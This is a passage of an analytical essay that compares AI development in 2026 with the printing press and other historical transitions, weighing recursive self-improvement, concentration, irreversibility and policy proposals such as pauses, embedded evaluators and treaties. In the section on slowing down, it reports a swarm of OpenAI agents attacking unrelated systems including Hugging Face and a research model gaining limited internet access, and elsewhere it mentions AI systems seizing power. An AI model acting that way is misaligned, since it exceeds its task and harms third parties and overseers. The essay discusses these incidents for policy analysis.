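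The comparison with print fits the AI agents of 2026 less well, because they act on their own. An agent is a model that carries out a series of steps without being directed at each one, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. According to a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), more than two-thirds of the company's researchers ran at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen. Someone supervising sixteen agents does not choose each step they take. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 that involved autonomous agents.

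Besides agents, AI's new mathematical proofs are a difficulty for the cultural-technology view. Gopnik and other colleagues argued in 2023 that AI models were good at imitation and poor at innovation. But by October 2026, as Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. The proofs drew on earlier mathematics, as all proofs do, but no person had written them before.

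Farrell and his colleagues have a good reply, because they count bureaucracies and markets as cultural technologies. A tax office makes thousands of decisions that no single official planned, and a market produces prices that nobody chose. People also still give AI agents their tasks. So the agents of 2026 weaken the comparison with a printing press more than they weaken the broader view of AI as a cultural technology, because that view can treat a team of agents as a new sort of bureaucracy.

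Agency matters most for the history of persecution. A manual or a broadcast could not hurt anyone until judges, soldiers or neighbors acted on it, and one senior official at Innsbruck stopped Kramer. A ruler with capable AI agents might need fewer willing officials, leaving fewer people who could refuse. Agency also makes it harder to hold someone responsible. When the king's printer left a word out of the Ten Commandments, the archbishop knew whom to punish, but a person who gives an AI agent a task may not foresee what it will do. This second problem is less new, since courts have long held employers responsible for what their employees do.

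### Concentration

Europe had hundreds of printers under many different rulers. By contrast, all twenty AI models that have held the lead since GPT-4, the best model of 2023, came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, by One Useful Thing's count. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) summarizes the latest report by an international panel, which found that a small number of American and Chinese organizations dominate frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day.

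The concentration of AI in a few companies would mean that two lessons from printing no longer hold. The first is that a government cannot control a new medium. All three leading AI companies are American, so one government could regulate them all, whereas no ruler in the Holy Roman Empire could regulate all its printers. The second, more hopeful lesson is that competition helps dissenters reach the public, as it helped Luther. If three companies supply the models that a billion people consult, whoever controls those companies has power more like the German government's power over radio in 1933.

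Open models, which anyone can download, weaken both conclusions. One Useful Thing counts 180 models now better than GPT-4 was at its release. Many of them are open, and nineteen of the 180 can run on a modern smartphone. In December 2026 the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open model was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Controls that apply only to the leading companies may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by less than a year, whereas the Paris list of banned authors reduced the printing of their works for decades.

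However, those gaps are between open models and the models that companies have chosen to release. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express, and its staff were already using its most capable internal model. The gap between what a company can use and what the public can download is therefore larger than the published gaps.

### Self-improvement

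Printers in 1790 still used a wooden hand press that Gutenberg would have recognized. Iron presses arrived around 1800, and steam-driven presses soon after. People developed page numbers, errata lists and copyright while adjusting to a machine that had hardly changed. AI, by contrast, changes every few months, and AI companies now use their models to develop better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement.

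The evidence on how much this speeds up AI research is mixed, even within one company. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. A Russian article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives the details. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to correct about 88% of the changes. The share of changes left entirely to agents had risen from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. From the beginning of April, Google's internal index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference could be due to chance.

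In November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said that recursive self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He also credited investments from six or seven months earlier and said there had been no great sudden change (Xataka, *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*).

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin made much the same claim as Kavukcuoglu in the week the October report came out, so the passing of a few weeks cannot fully explain the conflict. AI can do a great deal of useful work on its successor without making the whole project measurably faster, which explains part of it. The October figures are also too imprecise to rule out a real acceleration. And executives asking investors to accept about $205 billion of spending in one year have a reason to prefer the more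 exciting account.

OpenAI's figures suggest a modest acceleration in AI progress. Its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024. OpenAI's researchers told the company that the main ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people.

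The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion properly.

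Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. This can be consistent with the company improving its models only twice as fast, because AI may speed up only part of the work. If AI makes half of a project twelve times as fast and doesn't change the other half, the project takes 1/2 + 1/24, or 54%, of its former time, so it goes about 1.85 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

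Older technologies also helped to improve themselves. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and machine tools made better machine tools. Growth stayed steady because each improvement still needed iron, labor and time. AI research needs chips and experiments, so its growth may also stay steady. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. If the acceleration continues, people can no longer assume that the technology will stay roughly the same while they adjust to it.

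### Irreversibility

Europe had time to correct its mistakes. The negotiators of 1648 repaired the faults of the Peace of Augsburg, but only after 93 years and a war that killed about five million people. Dewar's advice to reach unintended consequences quickly depends on such repairs being possible.

Some failures of AI might be permanent. The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse worry about such failures in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which discusses AI systems seizing power, highly destructive new weapons, and the locking in of one group's values. A dictator's regime has usually been vulnerable to his death, or to soldiers who refuse to shoot. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, and did not age or change sides, a regime might last indefinitely.

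Repeated experiments are also harder to justify when a failure could be permanent. Suppose companies release a new generation of models every three months, and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that nobody can undo. The chance of getting through ten years without such a disaster is 0.99^40, or about 67%. If failures were reversible, a 1% chance of trouble each quarter might be acceptable for the sake of faster progress.

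The best reply to the worry is that the 1% is invented and nobody has a good way to replace it with a real figure. A disaster that has never happened leaves no data, and almost any policy can look justified if the imagined disaster is bad enough. Permanent losses are also nothing new. The Aztec and Inca states did not recover from the Spanish conquest, nor did the victims of the wars of religion, though Europe as a whole did. So AI differs from printing here only if it could do to everyone what earlier upheavals did to particular peoples. If it could, this difference would matter most, because past recoveries would give no reason to expect another.

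### AI as normal technology

Two well-known interpretations of these differences lead to opposite expectations. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect slow adjustment. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" even though both changed almost everything.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes three stages, each with its own pace. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns methods into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Diffusion spreads those products through society, as early adopters try them and then people and organizations change how they work. A test score measures progress in invention, but it is weak evidence of whether a product is useful or whether anyone will reorganize a hospital around it. In fields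 where mistakes are costly, the paper predicts that diffusion will lag behind the technology by decades, because organizations change slowly and regulators want proof of safety.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Many readers had adopted their view after finding OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, but they thought these readers might have misunderstood it, since it does not depend on how good any one model is. By the same reasoning, an impressive model is no reason to abandon it. This is consistent, but it means that only evidence about diffusion, which accumulates slowly, can count against their view. Narayanan and Kapoor also call the view almost tautological, and say they stated it because it contrasts with a rival worldview built around superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

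*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but objects that this does not put AI in the same class as past technologies. The objection is fair, because a process can start slowly and later become very fast. Slow early adoption is therefore consistent both with the view that AI is a normal technology and with the view that it isn't.

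### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in about ten years, perhaps starting before 2030. New technology comes from research, and until now people have done nearly all of it. Forethought, the research organization that published their paper, estimates in its summary, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that the amount of thinking AI models can do is growing more than twentyfold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by a few percent.

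Suppose AI currently does 1% as much useful research as all human researchers together. If that amount grew twentyfold each year, AI would do 20% as much as humans after one year, four times as much after two, and eighty times as much after three. Eighty times the effort would not bring eighty times the progress, because the easiest discoveries come first and many experiments take time. But the paper's argument requires only a tenfold acceleration, which the paper argues is likely even if developers stop adding computing power and AI never enters a loop of improving itself.

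If AI compressed history by a factor of ten, the twenty-five years between Hiroshima and the Non-Proliferation Treaty would shrink to two and a half. Parliaments and courts would not automatically work ten times as fast, so a government might face a new kind of weapon, then a threat of dictatorship, then a question about the rights of digital minds, each before it had dealt with the last.

The weakest step is the claim that AI will soon be able to take over the work of researchers in general. A model can propose a thousand drugs in an afternoon, but researchers still have to run trials and wait to see whether patients get better. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that laboratories and hospitals, like other organizations, change slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse can reply that AI companies do not have to wait for anyone else before automating their own research, and that faster AI research would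 produce better tools for the rest of science.

### What the evidence of 2026 shows

The two positions lead to different predictions, but many of these concern a stage AI has not reached. The table lists some observations that could distinguish between the positions.

| What to observe | Normal technology | A century in a decade | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI at work | Deep changes take decades | Rapid once AI can replace researchers | AI assisted 5.7% of tasks at the end of 2025 |
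| Output and jobs | Gradual effects | Eventually a sharp break | No large effects yet |
| Speed of AI research | People and experiments limit it | Accelerates as AI takes over | 1.9 times the earlier pace at Anthropic, no significant change at Google |
| Discoveries | Each field adjusts at its own pace | Fast progress across most of technology | Hundreds of open mathematical problems solved |

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In October 2026 Todd scored predictions from the previous eighteen months. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. AI reached 94% by September. The public and forecasters with the best records in geopolitics underestimated progress most, while AI experts came closer. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule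 of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen. The most striking error came from a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, whose median forecast for AI solving a major open mathematical problem was about 2054, some thirty years too late.

Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were twenty points too low on a test of hacking skills. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many people considered extreme, overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated that real progress was about 65% of the pace it described, and later raised this to 75%.

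Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, but they were right that it would not yet have large effects on output or employment. Todd made both predictions. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks this combination supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since the lack of disruption is more puzzling the better AI becomes. He has a point, although four years is too short to rule out a delay like the one with electrification.

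Performance on real work lies between the test scores and the economic statistics. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, found that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used a stricter standard, the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. He estimated this at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, and calculated that forecasts based on test scores were 33 and 41 times too high.

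Naam's comparison is a strong argument against using test scores to measure what AI can do unsupervised. It is a weaker argument against the idea that progress is fast, because a success rate on real work that doubles in about seven months is also fast progress. OpenAI warns, though, that employees may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved, so this trend is uncertain.

The evidence so far refutes neither position. It would count strongly against Narayanan and Kapoor if hospitals, courts and large companies handed important decisions to AI within a few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse's position would be weaker if AI could do nearly everything that researchers do and, several years later, new medicines and machines were still arriving at the old rate. AI research is currently the only field where evidence comes close to testing MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim, and the three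 leading companies report different results.

### Could AI also speed up adaptation?

People could use AI to adapt faster, but most of those who worry about pace assume that institutions will stay as slow as they have always been. In a September post, OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could also work on AI safety, help to secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous agents. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise see a chance for much better collective decision-making.

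Even if institutions adapt faster, they will fall behind if technology speeds up more than they do. Suppose institutions used to keep pace with technology, so that each decade brought ten years' worth of invention and ten years' worth of adjustment. If AI makes invention ten times as fast and adjustment five times as fast, a decade brings a hundred years' worth of invention and fifty years' worth of adjustment. Institutions would end the decade fifty years behind, despite adjusting faster than ever before.

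The history of print also suggests that AI would speed up some adjustments much more than others. It could do in minutes a job that one person can do alone, such as checking a quotation against its source. It would help less where people with opposed interests have to agree, as they did over copyright and the peace treaties. Drafting treaties faster would not have persuaded the Catholic princes of 1555 to give up their majority in the diet.

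Nobody yet has good data on whether automated research speeds up AI's capabilities more than it speeds up work on safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of the main things to find out. OpenAI's figures for different kinds of task are a small and rather discouraging clue. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of new models, but only 29% of the time at building the environments in which researchers train and test them.

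## Lessons proposed for AI, tested against the history

Governments and companies have to act before anyone knows how fast AI will change, and many of their advisers draw on earlier transitions. The table rates six of these advisers' recommendations. A recommendation counts as supported if following it worked in the past or ignoring it did harm, and if the cause of that result is also present with AI. It counts as supported with changes if only a narrower version passes that test.

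| Recommendation | Rating | What the history supports |
|---|---|---|
| Do not suppress the technology | Supported with changes | Leaving ideas and ordinary uses free while regulating particular dangers |
| Slow it down to gain time | Supported with changes | Slowing the research itself, at all the leading companies, with a plan for using the time |
| Build ways of checking early | Supported | Outside inspectors, backed by someone who can punish |
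| Keep producers many and competing | Supported with changes | Preventing monopoly, with close supervision of the most dangerous work |
| Agree rules between rivals before a crisis | Not supported | Drafting terms early, without counting on a full agreement |
| Compensate those who lose work | Supported | Replacing lost income as well as offering retraining |

### Do not suppress the technology

Dewar (1998), in *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, gave this advice about the internet. He had four weeks of funding and called the result "speculation of the highest order". He argued that the press was the first technology to let one person reach many, and that networked computers were the first to let many people reach many others. He therefore expected networked computers to have effects on the same scale as the press, most of them unintended. Copernicus, for instance, had set out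 to correct an ancient astronomy book and help reform the calendar.

Since governments could not foresee such results, Dewar advised them to try small experiments, watch for surprises and leave the internet unregulated. He admired how engineers set the internet's technical standards, in working groups open to anyone, by testing proposals on the network. As historical evidence, he argued that the countries that regulated the press least had gained the most. Catholic censorship made it risky to print Copernicus, for example, while Dutch printers could publish new science safely.

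Most of his forecasts have proved accurate. He thought the full effects would take decades to appear, and they did. His deliberately cautious guess was that 30% of American households would be online by 2010, and the actual figure was about 70%. He wrongly predicted that copyright would not work on networked computers, since film and music companies still make their money from copyright.

The advice has held up less well. The United States came fairly close to following it, with a 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and American companies came to dominate much of the internet. But China censored the internet heavily and produced some of the world's largest internet companies, partly by keeping foreign rivals out. Dewar's list of abuses included viruses, break-ins and users who urged strangers to harass someone, all of which grew with the network.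 In 2018 United Nations investigators reported that people had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a minority the army had driven out of Myanmar the year before.

Dewar's history was also too simple. He believed that Islamic empires had suppressed the press until the nineteenth century, but Schwartz found no Ottoman ban. England licensed books for most of the seventeenth century and still became a leader in science. The title page of Newton's *Principia*, published in 1687, carries the license Samuel Pepys gave it as president of the Royal Society. The decline of Italian scholarship under the Index is better evidence for Dewar. He mentions propaganda wars among the abuses of print, but he never weighs the wars of religion against print's benefits.

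In *This is what Martin Luther tells us about today's technological disruption*, written for the World Economic Forum on the five-hundredth anniversary of Luther's theses, Nicholas Davis was more concerned with the suppression of ideas. Luther had asked for a scholarly debate and got a battle of pamphlets. Davis recommends treating modern heresies as signs of where institutions are excluding people or breaking their promises. This is sensible advice about dissent, but it would not have helped Charles V decide what to do about the monasteries.

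AI researchers build on one another's work as Italian scholars did, so a broad ban on publishing would probably set research back a great deal. Whether to let anyone publish the most capable models for download is harder to decide. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both guarantee that freedom unconditionally and deal with catastrophic risks. He is right, although this doesn't show that any particular model is too dangerous to publish. Dewar's advice to reach the unintended consequences quickly works for spam, but not for a published model that helps people build a weapon.

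### Slow it down to gain time

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares studying the safety of that year's models to studying human psychology in bacteria. The models of 2026 are capable enough to fail in ways people can learn from. In one incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means making AI act as people intend, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

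In July, two months before his essay, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's next model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, explains that the company paused again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

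On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But in a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* scenario, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

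The two numbers measure different things. Six weeks is how late one company will start one training run, and two to three days is how much later AI will become dangerous. Most of the six weeks is not lost, because Anthropic's researchers keep working. They go on improving their methods with the best model they already have, and the delayed run can use whatever they discover. What they lose is the extra help that the new model would have given them during those weeks. Suppose it would make research 6% faster than the present model does. Getting it 42 days late then costs 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. (Lifland thinks the modeled figure is slightly too low.)

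Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to develop later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. A waiting period has more effect because it slows the research. The table gives Lifland's median estimates, assuming companies apply the rule to every new model.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
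|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long the rule would delay superintelligence. The estimated delay is longer than 60 days because the rule holds back one model after another, but 126 days is still much less than the one or two years Amodei was hoping for.

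Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the six-week delay, since only the company knew the original start date. Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before its shares went on sale. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may not have caused the rise, but investors did not think six weeks would cost much.

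In the past, delay helped only when people used the time. The difficulty of enriching uranium gave governments time to develop inspections, but the Empire's princes never used their long peace after 1555 to settle the dispute over the bishoprics. Amodei does list work to do during a delay. But an AI company that paused alone would lose money while its competitors continued, just as an Augsburg printer would have if he had stopped his press for six weeks in 1520 while his neighbors went on reprinting Luther.

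In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland also considers this rivalry, but he wants the United States to pause research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

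A slowdown would also postpone AI's benefits, such as the new cures and abundant robotic labor that Fist and Khan mention in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. They recommend preparing now for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, through policies that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. That is easier to defend than an immediate halt, but it helps only if governments can tell in time that a slowdown is needed.

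### Build ways of checking early

One way to help outsiders verify a pause is to let some of them work inside AI companies. Amodei's September essay proposed embedded evaluators, independent experts with roughly the same access as an employee. He took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. He wants the law to require such evaluators, but laws are slow. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He suggests that companies agree on voluntary standards in the meantime, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

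The history of print supports early checking because buyers could not judge most books for themselves, as with Kramer's manual and the edition that Flamsteed disowned. Buyers of AI systems have the same problem, since a hospital cannot see how the company trained the system it buys.

Anthropic gave six people from METR employee-like access in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators*, it promised not to veto their reports but kept the right to require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations, including METR. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks neither company has given the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. Even full access would guarantee little, since examiners worked inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis.

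American states have begun to write some of these checks into law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California already requires such reports within fifteen days. An Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July).

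A company can satisfy such laws on paper. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with the California law and keeps a different one for its own use, and he doubts that any reporting rules could stop a determined company from gaming them. The RAISE Act's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the act covers.

Acting early is not enough without penalties. The archbishop of Mainz issued an edict against faulty printing in 1485, but it failed because nobody gained by enforcing it. Thezvi saw a similar weakness in the first version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would create national rules like those of California and New York. That version would have permanently overridden the state laws and left enforcement to a single federal official, so nobody else could act if that official lost interest. The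 revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

### Keep producers many and competing

Dittmar and Seabold suggest on the LSE blog that their work on printers has implications for an age in which a few companies control the newest technology. Competition among printers lowered book prices, helped Protestant ideas to spread and made business manuals easier to get. More people in cities where printers competed went on to notable careers in trades and professions. The AI Futures Project also wants more producers. Its plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 includes spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

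Low prices do not seem to require many producers. AI has become cheaper far faster than books did, although only three companies have held the lead since 2023. The printing figures are consistent with this, since prices fell most where several firms replaced a local monopoly. There is therefore good evidence that monopoly is harmful, but only weak evidence that thirty producers are better than three.

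Whether spreading a radical idea was beneficial depends on the idea. Competition helped Luther find a publisher, but printers also found it worthwhile to publish the *Malleus*.

People who want AI development limited to a few closely supervised companies can cite the same printers. Official printers, who had council contracts to lose, were not among Luther's early supporters. An AI company with a valuable license might likewise refuse to sell something that a struggling rival would sell. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. This is another argument against having many companies at the frontier.

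But supervision by a small club also has drawbacks. England's licensed stationers kept books expensive, and Hatz cites the objection that a club of advanced countries would leave the rest of the world further behind, a complaint people also make about nuclear controls. Strict licensing for the few most dangerous models and open competition for everything else could mostly satisfy both sides. The AI Futures Project's plan is harder to carry out because inspectors would have more to watch.

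### Agree rules between rivals before a crisis

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Two weeks earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

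A year would be very quick compared with the religious settlements or nuclear arms control. The Peace of Augsburg came thirty-eight years after Luther's theses, and the Edict of Nantes came thirty-six years after the French wars began. The talks at Westphalia took five years by themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect twenty-four years after the Baruch Plan.

None of these agreements came before the crisis. The rivals signed when they had given up hope of winning outright, or when each could destroy the other. Hatz reports a similar explanation from Boudreaux and colleagues. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the later treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They see no comparable basis for an AI agreement yet.

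The reaction to Amodei's September essay was much like the reaction to Baruch. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei, but President Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Xi had some reason to, since Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips.

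The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years. The columnist in Semafor's *View* thinks the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale, because it needs world leaders to set aside politics and personal interest. He also notes that China says it is speeding up plans for a global organization for cooperation on AI. But Washington may view an organization founded by China much as Moscow viewed the one Baruch proposed.

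Smaller agreements are more realistic. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Hatz describes Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that sharing complex technology took a lot of trust because each side risked exposing secrets. A hotline exposes very few secrets, far fewer than inspecting a rival's training runs would.

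Early drafts can still be useful when the politics change. Henry IV built the Edict of Nantes from earlier edicts that had failed, and the negotiators of 1648 extended the use of a reference date, a device from 1555. Guterres's framework might be useful in the same way, even if the strongest powers refuse to sign it within his year.

### Compensate those who lose work

Makrehchi concludes from the Industrial Revolution that governments should retrain workers. The handloom weavers are the best evidence that displaced workers need some kind of help, because wages in general recovered too late for most of them. But the factories had few jobs to offer, so retraining would not have helped many of the weavers, who needed money instead.

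Parliament rejected a minimum wage for cotton weavers in 1808 and refused to regulate their pay in the 1830s. Yet in that same decade the state found £20 million to compensate slave owners for the loss of the people they had enslaved, who received nothing. The owners had allies in Parliament, while most weavers could not vote. Nobody can measure how well compensation would have worked for the weavers, but there is little reason to think it would have slowed the spread of the power loom.

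The same cause is present with AI wherever it replaces workers faster than new kinds of work appear. It is uncertain whether this has happened yet. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs*. They named AI only as a possible cause. They also found that the gap came from people never being hired, not from layoffs. A program for dismissed workers would not cover these people, and a graduate who never got a first job cannot prove that AI was the reason. Broader income support would reach more of them but cost more.

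A tax on AI companies' profits is an obvious way to pay that cost. Allen's account suggests that such a tax would leave less money for investment, but this drawback matters less for AI companies. Anthropic's stock market debut alone raised $81 billion in November.
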